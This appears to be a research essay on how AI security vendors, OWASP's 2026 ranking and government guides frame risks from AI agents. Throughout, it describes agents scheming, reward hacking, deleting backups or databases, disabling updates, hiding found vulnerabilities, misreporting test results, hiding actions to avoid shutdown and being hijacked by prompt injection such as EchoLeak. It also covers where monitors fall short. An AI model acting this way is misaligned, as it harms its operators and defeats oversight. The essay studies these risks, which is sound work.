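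Shorter vendor pages differ on whether to include misalignment in the definition of rogue agents. Alice describes them as "malicious or compromised", and Aikido as "compromised or misaligned". PointGuard AI lists scheming, in which an agent appears compliant while pursuing a hidden goal, and reward hacking, in which it games the measure of its success. In PointGuard's example, an agent told to cut costs deletes the company's backups because that saves the most money. PointGuard then offers its own kill switches and guardrails.

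A few vendors do trace misbehaviour to training. Polymer explains that a model trained to maximise a reward, such as for being persuasive or completing goals, may develop strategies that score well but violate people's expectations. In 2024 Trend Micro distinguished "accidental" rogue AI from AI that attackers subvert, and quoted the safety lab Apollo Research's finding that o1-preview, an OpenAI model, had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming. The first remedy Trend Micro then gave was to make sure the agent's data and tools are safe.

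A practitioner who read several of these pages would come across most of the important ideas about alignment failures, so vendors have not hidden them. Vendors describe the failures in quite different ways, but their remedies vary much less and are mainly the ones OWASP recommends, which the vendors also sell. In condition branding, drug companies changed how doctors saw a disease before offering the drug. Security vendors often describe the problem reasonably, but narrow the discussion when they turn to what the reader should do.

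### Guidance from governments

Cyber security agencies have no product to sell, so their guidance is a useful comparison. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote its guide to AI agents with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide covers goal misalignment and deceptive behaviour under their own headings, separately from malicious exploitation. In the agencies' example of misalignment, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible disables security updates to avoid restarts. They also warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, or conceal vulnerabilities it finds.

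The agencies are far more cautious than the vendors about using agents at all. They recommend agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and suggest considering other solutions, including dropping work of little value. A company that sells protection for agents loses any customer who takes that advice. None of the four longer vendor guides, from Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, Microsoft and Auth0, recommends nearly as much caution.

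Other parts of the government guidance look much like the vendors'. The agencies' section on rogue agents is about compromised ones, and their example of behavioural risk is an agent that deletes firewall logs because a malicious insider asked it to. Since these agencies have nothing to sell, some of the attacker-centred teaching probably comes from the habits of the security profession and would exist without vendors' money. The lack of advice to use fewer agents or wait is a stronger sign of commercial influence on the vendors' teaching.

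### Two examples put to the test

Two of the agencies' examples, the agent that disables security updates and the one that conceals vulnerabilities, show the uses and limits of the vendors' advice.

An agent that disables updates has found a shortcut to its assigned goal, with no attacker involved. Two of the four measures that Palo Alto Networks recommends for rogue agents would not catch this, because switching off an update neither leaks data nor contacts a hacker's server. A monitor might flag the change if someone had defined it as abnormal. The surest protection would be to deny the agent permission to change update settings, which fits the guide's advice to give agents no more access than they need. The example therefore supports the vendors' argument for software-enforced limits, because an instruction to leave updates alone would work only if the agent followed it.

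An agent that conceals vulnerabilities is harder to fit into a vendor's guide. Suppose a company uses an agent to look for flaws in its software, and the agent finds ten but reports only nine. The agent has used only the access its task requires, and its report contains nothing for a filter to block. The company could test for this by planting known flaws and checking whether the agent reports them.

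Buyers would do better to learn of the tendency before deploying the agent, which requires tests of the underlying model. The Apollo Research finding quoted by Trend Micro shows that such tests exist, so buyers can ask for them.

### What buyers can install, what they can ask for and what only developers can change

| Who can act | Examples | Effect on an alignment failure | In the four longer vendor guides? |
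|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer, by installing or configuring something | narrow permissions, sandboxes, monitoring, approval steps, kill switches | limits the damage and may expose the failure | yes, in all four |
| A buyer, by asking the developer | results of alignment tests, system cards, warning of changes to the model | helps the buyer pick a model, restrict its use or wait | no |
| Only the developer | what training rewards, which tests a model must pass, whether to release it | can reduce or remove the cause | no |

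System cards are documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and known problems. A practitioner can read one in an hour or two without buying a product. Snyk comes closest to recommending this. It suggests reviewing an agent's components, including the model version, but does not suggest finding out how that version behaved in tests. OWASP's longer document is better than any of the four guides because it includes training and refers readers to the developers' research.

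Leaving out the third row is easy to defend, since the guides' readers cannot retrain a model. Leaving out the second is more serious, because buyers can ask about test results. Even imperfect results would help a practitioner decide which of two models to trust with customers' accounts. However, the results usually come from the company selling the model, and the government agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. A small firm may also have only the published card to go on, while a large bank can expect fuller answers.

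Vendors are right to give the first row attention. Velida's Biotrackr chatbot, for example, has 12 tools that can only read data. If its model began to behave destructively for any reason, it could not delete data or browse the web. Velida can also disable the chatbot's identity in seconds without shutting down the rest of the system.

Velida also describes a failure that these measures would not stop, in which the model consistently underestimates how many calories its user is eating. The model could do this with only permitted tools, and probably with no more than the one to three tool calls that Velida considers normal for a question. This would not trigger the alert Velida proposes for answers with more than five calls. Velida accepts that plausible but wrong answers could go unnoticed for days or weeks. Checking a sample of the chatbot's answers against the stored records, especially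 after each change of model, would be more likely to catch them.

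## Do practitioners' fears match the record of AI incidents?

The gaps in vendors' guides would matter less if the guides gave their best coverage to the dangers that most often cause harm. OWASP published some useful evidence on this in August 2026. The latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications is still based mainly on practitioners' votes, but OWASP (2026) also drew on thousands of recorded incidents. Comparing the votes with the incidents shows where practitioners' priorities differ from the problems people have reported, but it cannot show why practitioners voted as they did.

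### How OWASP built the 2026 ranking

The earlier editions ranked risks by practitioners' votes alone, according to Respan (2026), which sells tools for monitoring AI agents and testing them with attacks. ReversingLabs, a vendor of software supply chain security, interviewed Steve Wilson about the new method, which had three steps:

1. The project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, which catalogue security flaws in software, and from a database of harms involving AI.
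2. It built classifiers, programs that read each record and assign it to a type of risk. They found enough detail to sort 6,639 of the records. The other 1,075, about 14%, dropped out.
3. It combined the two sources, giving the votes three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter.

The project's leaders wanted the list to remain a consensus of practitioners, and worried that one noisy year of data could override the judgement of hundreds of people. They thought a quarter of the weight was enough for the data to move an entry when it differed widely from practitioners' judgement. Their caution seems reasonable, because 6,639 incidents are a thin record compared with the data behind OWASP's older list for web applications, which covers more than 2.8 million applications, according to Respan.

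| 2026 | Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | input makes the model follow instructions its operator did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | private data reaches someone who should not have it | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | the system has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | a model, dataset or component from outside is faulty or tampered with | 3 |
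| 5 | Data and model poisoning | someone corrupts what the model learns from or looks up | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | runaway use drives up costs or stops the service | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | a wrong answer looks credible enough to act on | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | instructions or other material meant only for the model leak out | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | the search system that selects what the model reads has flaws | 8 |
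| 10 | Improper output handling | other software uses the model's output without checking that it is safe | 5 |

All ten categories from OWASP's 2025 list remain in the 2026 list, although system prompt leakage has been broadened and renamed hidden context exposure. Unbounded consumption rose four places, more than excessive agency, although Invicti, a company that sells security testing, calls excessive agency's rise the biggest on the list in its blog post *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Improper output handling fell the furthest, even though OWASP widened it to include insecure code written by AI assistants. A risk can fall in the ranking without becoming less serious, because other risks can overtake it.

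### Two large gaps

Prompt injection came first in the vote, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top on incidents, the largest gap of any risk on the list. Counting incidents moved it up two places, to seventh.

OWASP's definition of misinformation covers any incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a decision or an automated action. In Invicti's example, a developer asks a coding assistant to check a program for problems. The assistant reports a serious flaw that does not exist and files an urgent ticket, which an engineer spends three hours investigating. If the assistant could also change the program, it might try to fix code that already worked. Invicti suggests that many teams still judge this risk as if a person will read the answer and have a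 chance to doubt it, although another program may now act on it immediately.

Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, another vendor's post, describes practitioners as "calibrated to attacker-driven risk" and claims, based on the incidents, that the most expensive failures had no attacker. The first claim is only partly right. Infosecurity Magazine explains that sensitive information disclosure, in second place, typically happens when users accidentally enter private data that the model later reveals to others. Excessive agency, which ranked high in both the vote and the incidents, also covers a model's own errors. Voters therefore took some failures without attackers seriously, but they ranked wrong answers from the model low. The second claim goes beyond the data, because a count of incidents does not measure their cost, and a hundred wrong answers could easily cost less than one stolen customer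 database.

The match between practitioners' fears and the incident record on excessive agency helps companies that sell control over agents. Michael Bargury of Zenity said in OWASP's September announcement that the ranking "tells enterprises where to start", and he recommended containing what a fooled agent can reach. Zenity employs one of the list's two leads. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and permission software, told ReversingLabs that containment is fundamentally a question of identity and authorisation. Both may be right, but each recommended the kind of control that his own company provides.

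In *The hardest AI security problems...*, Constantin (2026) advises readers to remember that Wilson, the list's co-lead, is also an executive at a security company. Wilson's recommendations are fairly modest: read-only tools, access limited to what the user could already see, a checkpoint between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. A company could do most of this without buying a new product.

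Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the high rank for excessive agency. He argues that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security flaws, so restricting it could leave an organisation less secure. He also expects security professionals who hear "contain the damage" to add another gate or approval step, but he thinks they should instead get faster at detecting failures and tracing their causes. His alternative assumes that the system can be trusted to repair itself, which an alignment failure would put in doubt.

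### How much the weighting matters

The choice of weights matters most where the vote and the incidents disagree. Suppose, using invented ranks, that one risk comes first in the vote and twelfth in the incidents, while another comes ninth in the vote and second in the incidents. If each risk's score is a weighted average of its two ranks, and a lower score means a higher place on the list, then which risk places higher depends on the weight given to the vote. The averaging is an illustration, not OWASP's formula.

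| Weights | First in votes, twelfth in incidents | Ninth in votes, second in incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Votes 75%, incidents 25% | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75 | 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25 |
| Votes 50%, incidents 50% | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 12 = 6.5 | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5 |

The risk practitioners favour ranks well ahead when votes get three-quarters of the weight, but behind when the weights are equal. The order changes when votes get about 56% of the weight, so two people who both wanted votes to count for at least half could still rank these risks in opposite orders.

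OWASP cannot have simply averaged ranks like this, because prompt injection would probably have lost first place. It ranked first in the vote but outside the top ten on incidents, so it would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, which ranked similarly in both, would score 2 if it came second in both, and the lower score would place it higher.

A formula based on the size of each risk's vote could give OWASP's result, because a large enough lead in the vote can make up for a very low incident count. Suppose votes and incidents are each scored out of 100, with votes weighted at 0.75 and incidents at 0.25. If prompt injection scored 100 for votes and 10 for incidents, its total would be 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 = 77.5. Disclosure, with scores of 75 and 80, would come second with 76.25.

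Alternatively, the project's leaders may have used their own judgement to keep prompt injection at the top. ReversingLabs reports that the balance of votes and incidents determined every final ranking, but Invicti says prompt injection stayed first mainly because of how OWASP explained its low incident count. The difference matters because leaders who work for security companies have more room to favour a familiar risk, even unconsciously, if they interpret the data after seeing it than if they apply a formula they chose beforehand.

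### The "defense effect"

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to stop prompt injection that few clear cases reach a public database. This is reasonable in principle, since a country that vaccinates nearly every child against measles will also record few cases, and that is no reason to stop vaccinating. But doctors can check that vaccination is the cause by looking at places where fewer children get the vaccine. Without a similar check, OWASP's explanation is very hard to refute, because both a high count and a low one would fit the view that prompt injection is a serious threat.

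OWASP also argues that the public count understates a risk that mature teams "already spend real money holding off". That spending is poor evidence of how large the risk is, because vendors' teaching may have influenced what the teams buy.

Wilson's account of prompt injection also complicates the explanation. He told ReversingLabs that security people now consider it as unavoidable as death and taxes, and that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. If attacks keep getting through, the defences responsible for the low count are probably those that limit the damage afterwards. That would support narrow permissions more than filters that inspect prompts. Oddly, data leaks still feature heavily in the incident record, although organisations have been defending against them for much longer than against prompt injection.

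Several other explanations would produce the same low count:

| Why recorded injections might be rare | What else should be true | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Defences work | poorly defended organisations suffer many more successful attacks | compare attempts and successes at similar organisations with and without the defences |
| Attackers seldom try | even unprotected systems attract few attempts | set up decoy AI applications and count the attacks |
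| Victims do not notice or do not report it | many successful attacks never became public | search stored logs from a random sample of organisations |
| Classifiers file the attack under its result | many leaks and harmful actions began with an injection | reread a sample of incidents and record the first cause separately from the final harm |

The last check would be the easiest, because OWASP already has the records. An attack through EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot, would begin with a hidden instruction in an email and end with private messages leaving the company. A classifier that had to choose one category could reasonably file it under sensitive information disclosure. If this happened often, the count for prompt injection would be too low and the counts for its consequences too high, regardless of how good anyone's defences were.

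Vendors could help with the first check by publishing how many injection attempts their tools detect and how many get through. But those figures would cover only organisations that had bought protection, so someone else would have to supply data on organisations without it. Newer forms of attack already allow a partial test. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as mostly undefended. If good defences explain the low count for text attacks, a much larger share of these newer attacks should succeed.

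Defenses against prompt injection probably explain part of the low count, since many teams take the risk seriously and some of their measures must work. But Invicti overstates this when it calls the low count "a measure of defensive spend". OWASP's hypothesis is plausible, but its incident data cannot distinguish that hypothesis from the others in the table.

### What gets into an incident database

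The incident count for misinformation needs as much scrutiny as the one for prompt injection. Vulnerability databases list flaws in particular products, often because a researcher reported them. A flaw can get an entry even if nobody exploits it. Many of the records may describe potential rather than actual harm, although Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs quotes, describes the incident data as showing what has caused real-world harm.

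A chatbot's wrong answer is not the kind of flaw that usually goes into a vulnerability database, so most of the misinformation incidents probably came from the database of AI harms. In that case the ranking depends on how many records the project took from each source. Here is an example with invented numbers:

- A vulnerability database has 1,000 records, of which 100 concern prompt injection and none concern misinformation.
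- A harm database also has 1,000 records, of which 10 concern prompt injection and 200 concern misinformation.
- Together they contain 200 cases of misinformation and 110 of prompt injection, so misinformation comes out ahead.
- With three times as many vulnerability records in the same proportions, prompt injection would lead by 310 to 200.

The underlying risks stay the same in this example. The harm database could also mix different kinds of falsehood. A lawyer trusting an invented court case is a very different problem from a fraudster using a chatbot to write fake news, and only the first fits OWASP's definition well. Classifiers that failed to separate the two would overstate how often models mislead their own users.

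A record of AI incidents depends heavily on its collector's rules for what to include. The public dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, which OWASP may or may not have used, has more than 7,000 entries. They include real breaches and misuse, but also published vulnerabilities, researchers' demonstrations and detailed findings from red teams, who attack systems to test them. The dataset also has an entry for each test in garak, NVIDIA's tool for scanning language models for weaknesses. Its sources include the blogs of dozens of security companies, among them Lakera, Palo Alto Networks, Zenity and SentinelOne.

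The dataset leaves out harms from unfairness or bias that have no security element. An AI agent that gave its user a false report, with no attacker and no breach, would not clearly meet any of the dataset's criteria for an incident. Practitioners' fears might well match this dataset better than they match OWASP's incidents, but only because people with similar training and interests would have decided both what to fear and what to record.

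New reporting laws could give incident databases more complete records of attacks, but not of other failures. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. Constantin explains that the law covers products, not how a company deploys an AI agent. If a bank's agent makes a costly mistake without being attacked, the law does not require the bank to report it.

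### Why misinformation is a rough proxy for alignment failures

Misinformation incidents are mainly reliability failures, in which the model lacks the right information or misinterprets a question but still produces a plausible answer. The causes OWASP lists include hallucinations (confident statements with no basis), ambiguous prompts and biased data. An incident would be an alignment failure only if the model had learned to pursue a goal that the false answer advanced.

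Suppose a coding agent reports that a program passed all its tests when two failed. The agent may have misread the results, in which case a more capable model would probably make the mistake less often. But if training rewarded the agent for reporting success whether or not the tests passed, a more capable version might just write more convincing reports. Someone reading an incident database would see the same false statement in both cases.

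The distinction is not always this sharp. If developers didn't reward a model for admitting ignorance during training, it could have learned to guess, and some ordinary hallucinations would then be partly a result of what they rewarded. The incident counts don't show how many incidents arose this way. If 1,000 of the 6,639 incidents were misinformation, and one in 50 of those came from something a model had learned to pursue, only 20 would be alignment failures. The other 980 would account for almost all of misinformation's high ranking.

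Alignment failures could also appear under other headings. For example, an incident database might list the Replit agent's deletion of a production database as excessive agency and its misleading answers as misinformation. OWASP covers many risks from autonomous agents in a separate agentic list, whose Rogue Agents entry groups hijacked agents with misaligned ones.

A more recent case shows how easily a label can hide an incident's cause. In July 2026, evaluation agents belonging to OpenAI discovered and shared a previously unknown flaw and used it to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* (Cross, 2026) reports that no human attacker was involved and classifies the incident as supply chain risk. That makes sense for companies that depend on Hugging Face, but a practitioner who saw only the label would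 probably picture a criminal tampering with a model. To decide whether the incident was an alignment failure, an investigator would need to know what instructions the agents had and what they were trying to achieve.

ReversingLabs reports that OWASP's leaders believe they now have evidence for their general advice, which is to limit the damage a fooled model can do. The incidents support the premise that models fail in practice. They are much weaker evidence on whether the advice works, because testing that would require comparing systems that follow it with systems that do not.

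To counter misinformation, OWASP recommends checking claims before anything acts on them and basing answers on authoritative, current sources. This would help with many honest mistakes, but less with a model that had learned to misreport its own work, particularly if the same model did the checking. Mend.io similarly argues that the program checking AI-written code should not come from the same model family as the one that wrote it, since the two could share blind spots.

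### Whose fears did OWASP measure?

OWASP's vote surveyed participants in an OWASP project, some of whom work for vendors, and they may not resemble practitioners in general. A CISO who has just bought an AI customer service agent might worry most about wrong refunds or bad publicity, and might never have heard of the vote.

One practitioner's guesses did match the vote closely. Before checking the new list, Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, part of a Taiwanese series on securing LLM applications, wrote down the three risks that seemed most important: prompt injection, excessive permissions and revealing too much information. These are the top three on the 2026 list, in a slightly different order, and none is about the model giving a wrong answer. Eric was already writing about LLM security and presumably knew OWASP's earlier work, so the match could reflect sound judgement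 or familiarity with the older lists.

Ironscales, an email security vendor, surveyed 501 IT and security professionals in the US in October 2026. Cross reports that most organisations deploying AI agents had already experienced a security incident involving one. The finding suggests that practitioners have practical reasons to worry about agents, but it doesn't show which dangers they fear most. "Security incident" could also cover both a compromised agent and one that deleted the wrong file, depending on how Ironscales phrased the question.

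The company also benefits from alarming results, because they attract attention to its research and products. Even a random sample of 501 people would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, and the subgroup whose organisations use agents is presumably smaller. The bigger danger, as with surveys of cybercrime losses, is that people who have had an incident may be more willing to respond.

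A better survey would ask practitioners to name their main worries before showing them any list, since OWASP's categories could easily prompt their answers. It would then describe each danger in plain language, including an agent that hides its own mistakes without having been attacked. Someone with nothing to sell would need to pay for the survey and publish the full questionnaire.

### The gap does not show that vendors caused it

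Vendors teach a great deal about prompt injection, and practitioners rank it first despite its low incident count. This fits the hypothesis that vendors' funding influences practitioners' fears, but the same gap could easily have appeared without that funding. OWASP asked about security risks, and many voters probably consider wrong answers a quality problem for the application's developer. Voters had also seen prompt injection ranked first on both earlier lists, while misinformation, which the 2023 edition called overreliance, was ninth both times. OWASP did not publish a comparison of votes with incidents for those editions, so there is no earlier gap to help judge whether vendors' growing involvement has widened it.

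Vendors have also acknowledged the gap. Invicti, Respan and Mend.io all point out that misinformation ranked low in the vote, and Mend.io argues against practitioners' priorities more forcefully than OWASP does. By contrast, a summary of the list in the trade publication SC Media, "produced in partnership with" the OWASP project, covers the ranking but doesn't mention the incident data.

Products can also address misinformation, at least in part. Mend.io warns that the costliest failures involve no attacker, then advertises tools that check code written by AI assistants. If vendors can sell protection against wrong answers too, their commercial interests alone do not explain why practitioners ranked misinformation so low.

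## How far does the medical evidence carry over, and what else could explain the pattern?

Practitioners might rank prompt injection first and a model's wrong answers near the bottom for reasons that have nothing to do with who paid for their training. Medicine gives us reason to suspect the funding, because sponsored courses there probably lead doctors to favour the sponsor's drug. That evidence applies to security only to the extent that the two fields are alike at each step between the funding and its effect on practitioners.

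### Funding and content

Learners in both fields need credits, and many of their sponsors have a product to sell. Practitioners may be easier to influence than doctors, though, because they start with less knowledge of the subject. A doctor on a sponsored course about blood pressure has been to medical school and owns textbooks that cover it. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build AI agents. Nine said the field was too new for their organisation to have established practices or expertise, and one reported "zero resources available". The people who secure these agents probably face the same shortage. A vendor's free guide is likely to influence readers more if it is the first thing they read on the subject.

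The teaching is also recent. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about adversarial machine learning, which covers attacks that make a model misclassify things or leak its training data. Nearly half had not heard of it. The others had mostly learned of it from research papers, podcasts and social media, and a few had at university. The researchers knew of no commercial certificate in the subject and no course on it on either of the two big online platforms they named. Vendors' AI courses can hardly have shaped what these people thought in 2023, though they may have influenced practitioners since.

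Security has no equivalent of the ban on promoting unapproved drugs, so a vendor can describe a threat and advertise the remedy in the same lesson. This makes the vendor's interest easier to spot, but learners have less to check the lesson against, because prompt filters come with nothing like a drug label. The clearest evidence of bias in the binge-eating courses was that they left out harms printed on the drug's label.

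AI security vendors also face more competition than Shire did. Shire paid for all 27 binge-eating courses and made the only drug approved for the disorder, whereas dozens of vendors sell protection for AI systems and have good reason to point out each other's omissions. That should weaken any bias towards one company's product, but not the vendors' shared preference for solutions that involve installing a product.

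Vendors' researchers also find real flaws. Aim Security found EchoLeak in Microsoft's Copilot. The flaw has an entry in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) cites the entry as critical. Nobody disputes that an outsider could have made Copilot give away private information, whereas psychiatrists can argue about whether a promoted disorder exists. A demonstration like this shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it happens or whether it matters more than a failure that nobody was paid to look for.

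### From belief to practice

Security practitioners may well share doctors' confidence that marketing does not sway them, since distrusting other people's claims is part of their job, but that is a guess.

The medical analogy is weakest for purchasing decisions. Doctors write thousands of prescriptions, mostly on their own authority, so researchers can detect a change of 2%. A CISO might choose a platform for securing AI agents once every few years, with auditors, a finance director and a purchasing department involved. Researchers could not detect an effect as small as those in the better medical studies from such decisions. There might also be no effect, because a sponsor would have to sway several people with different training.

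Some evidence suggests that what people know about AI risk has little to do with how carefully they work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 147 of 201 developers who used AI coding agents knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or worrying practice, involving agents. These developers were more likely than the rest to approve agents' actions without close review (odds ratio 2.76, 95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78, adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents). If 30% of the developers who knew of none approved actions this way, the figure for those who knew of at least one would be about 54%. Hearing about incidents probably does not make people careless. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and tire of reading approval requests, and the adjustment may not capture all of that. But the result does not fit easily with the idea that awareness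 alone makes people cautious.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in 2023, about one in seven of them at cybersecurity companies. They analyzed what outsiders could reach, such as the training data, the model and its outputs, but not which dangers these people feared or how they had learned about them. Knowledge of security, or of AI security in particular, had no statistically significant correlation with any of these settings. According to Mink and colleagues, an earlier survey by Grosse's team found that knowledge of AI security influenced how concerned people were about attacks. So a course might change what practitioners worry about without changing their systems much. However, the 2023 survey would have missed weak effects, because it ran 56 tests with a strict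 threshold that correlations of about 0.23 only just passed.

If practitioners' fears have little effect on how they work, sponsored courses may do less harm than critics expect, and independent courses may also do less good.

### A missing yardstick

Anyone who says that alignment failures get too little attention needs to know how much attention they deserve. Trials and disease surveys supply much of that answer for drugs. For example, a reader could show that a quiz question on binge eating was misleading because somebody had measured how many adults have the disorder.

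AI risks have nothing comparable. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out that many of these risks have not yet materialised, so there are no base rates, and that AI changes too quickly for past incidents to be a good guide. They rely instead on a companion study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), in which 272 experts gave estimates over three anonymous rounds and could revise them after seeing each other's reasons. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI by 2030 at 9% if companies and governments take cost-effective precautions, and about eight percentage points higher if they add none.

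The researchers describe such figures as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies. "Catastrophic" here means, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A bank can't use these figures to estimate how often its email assistant will misreport its own work. Practitioners could therefore be badly underrating alignment failures or rating them about right, and neither they nor their critics could prove which with the available data.

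The medical evidence supports the prediction that sponsored teaching will draw attention towards problems the sponsor can address, but it gives no usable estimate of how large the effect would be in security.

### What each explanation predicts

At least four other explanations could account for the same priorities without any influence from sponsors. All of them could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

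| Main cause of practitioners' priorities | What we should find |
|---|---|
| Vendors fund the teaching | people who take more sponsored courses rank alignment failures lower than colleagues in similar jobs |
| Practitioners deploy models and cannot retrain them | people who train or adapt models worry more about alignment failures than people who only deploy them |
| The field has always thought about attackers | practitioners overlook failures without an attacker even if they have never taken a vendor's course |
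| Law and customers demand data protection first | priorities follow legal duties and contracts, and shift when those change |
| Prompt injection deserves its rank | investigators with no defence to sell also trace a lot of harm to it |

### Who can change the model?

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on security staff. It draws on interviews with 25 people from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. All of them worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Several believed they had no control over problems inside the model. One engineer worried that bias in a model could hide rare attacks, but said "it's really not up to us". Others said they lacked the data or expertise to train a model themselves.

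Experts on AI risk largely agree with them. Saeri and colleagues' panel placed most of the responsibility on the developers of general-purpose models and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. The researchers add that for some of the most severe harms, including those from misalignment, action by the organisations that deploy AI would come too late or be too small. If so, it is sensible for a practitioner to spend the week tightening permissions and leave those harms to developers and governments.

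But practitioners have more say over models than this suggests. Almost half of the people in Grosse and colleagues' survey fine-tuned another company's model, meaning that they trained it further on their own data. That share is probably too high for today's security teams, because the researchers were looking for people who worked directly with models or data and turned away those who only used tools such as ChatGPT. The security staff whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed, however, said they routinely tracked which models performed best and always used up-to-date ones. People who already compare models on performance could also compare them on tests for deception, so being unable to retrain a model doesn't explain why they wouldn't.

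Practitioners also tend to pass responsibility to others. One data worker in Mink and colleagues' study said that protecting models was the security programmer's job. Fifteen of the 35 IBM developers described having limited ownership of risks that came from another team's components or fell outside their role. The security staff said it was the model provider's job. An agent that misreports its own work could therefore end up being nobody's responsibility, even without any influence from sponsors.

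### A field built around attackers

Security people learn to ask who might attack a system and how. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), the literature on AI security has converged on a few catalogues of threats. Three come from OWASP, which publishes two Top 10 lists and a newer one about the add-on skills that agents use. Another is ATLAS, in which the non-profit MITRE sorts 84 techniques under 16 tactics, or attacker goals. A practitioner who works through ATLAS entry by entry will always be thinking about an adversary.

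*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) compared the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products with 1,130 recorded AI incidents and 359 research papers. The companies and the researchers both concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, while most of the incidents were about the safety of content, such as harmful output. Some of the researchers' focus was built into the sample, because the papers came from security conferences. The comparison still shows that academics with no product to sell can have much the same priorities as companies that sell one.

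In interviews, Thurner and colleagues asked participants to rate five risks: hallucinations, bias, over-reliance on the model, data leaks, and drift in the model's performance. They deliberately left out attacks on the model, yet participants kept bringing up prompt injection and data poisoning without being asked. Alignment failures were not on the list either, but attacks are the only unlisted risk that the paper reports as a separate theme.

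Even so, participants in almost every interview gave their highest rating to over-reliance, a risk that doesn't require an attacker. Security staff can evidently take such a risk seriously when someone brings it up. But they feared it mainly because an analyst who trusted the model too much might miss a real intrusion, so their concern still involved an attacker indirectly.

This explanation is hard to separate from sponsorship. Vendors have long funded security conferences and research, and may have helped form the habit before anyone sold protection for AI. They may therefore have influenced even practitioners who have never attended a vendor's AI webinar.

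### Law, customers and the case for prompt injection

Eleven of the 35 developers in Lee and colleagues' study ranked risks partly by the legal or financial penalties for breaking rules, such as Europe's data protection law. Nine considered what clients or the business currently cared about. One ranked leaks of personal data near the top because "clients are always concerned" about them. Another had put off addressing the risk that an agent might exploit its users' trust, because that work was scheduled for later in the product's development. Customers also influence training. One participant in Mink and colleagues' study had taken certificates to convince large clients that the company cared about data privacy.

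Large companies' public statements fit this explanation. Saeri and colleagues searched for 24 kinds of AI risk in annual reports and other documents collected in early 2026 from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the top 100 companies, 41 acknowledged a risk of discrimination, 26 of privacy loss and only two of misalignment.

Of the 13 companies in that group that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination and 2 acknowledged misalignment. These companies build the models, so they don't depend on security vendors' webinars to learn about misalignment. Something else must explain why most of them didn't mention it. Companies may be readier to report discrimination and privacy risks because they already have legal duties on those subjects. A company can also worry about a risk in private and leave it out of its annual report. The sample excludes several leading developers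 that are not publicly traded, and they may be more forthcoming.

Prompt injection may also deserve its place at the top. Microsoft's security response team calls indirect prompt injection, where the hostile instruction is hidden in material the model reads, one of the most prevalent techniques in real incidents, according to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026). Microsoft handles incidents that never reach a public database, so it may have better evidence than OWASP's low count. But the same paper lists a prompt injection detector that Microsoft sells. A technique can also be very common among attacks without causing more harm than failures that involve no attack. A team that responds to attacks would see those failures less often.

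Practitioners can't retrain models, and they are in the habit of looking for attackers. These two facts probably explain more of the pattern than sponsorship does, because both are also true of people whom vendors have barely taught. Commercial interest is a more plausible explanation than either for why vendors' guides leave out steps that a buyer could easily take, such as asking a developer for test results.

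### What if vendors make people worry more?

Vendors now sell products that protect against rogue agents. A company selling a kill switch has a strong incentive to tell practitioners that an agent may turn on its owner, so commercial interest might spread concern about misalignment instead of suppressing it. This is a serious objection to the idea that sponsorship leads practitioners to neglect alignment failures, and the medical evidence strengthens it. Drug companies heavily promoted awareness of low sexual desire and binge eating among doctors once they had drugs to treat them.

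The hypothesis holds up only in a different form. Practitioners may increasingly worry about misalignment but picture it as vendors tend to, as an insider who has turned malicious and whom the right tool can catch. They would then buy monitoring and feel they had dealt with the problem. A survey asking whether they feared "rogue agents" would show plenty of concern, but not how narrowly they understood the risk.

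This version could fit any result, because its supporters could count both high and low concern as signs of vendors' influence. To be testable, it has to make a prediction in advance. For example, it could predict that people who take sponsored courses will rank the risk of rogue agents higher than other people do, but will be less likely to ask how a model behaved in tests, choose another model or delay a deployment. If they take those steps just as often as other people, the hypothesis is wrong in this form too.

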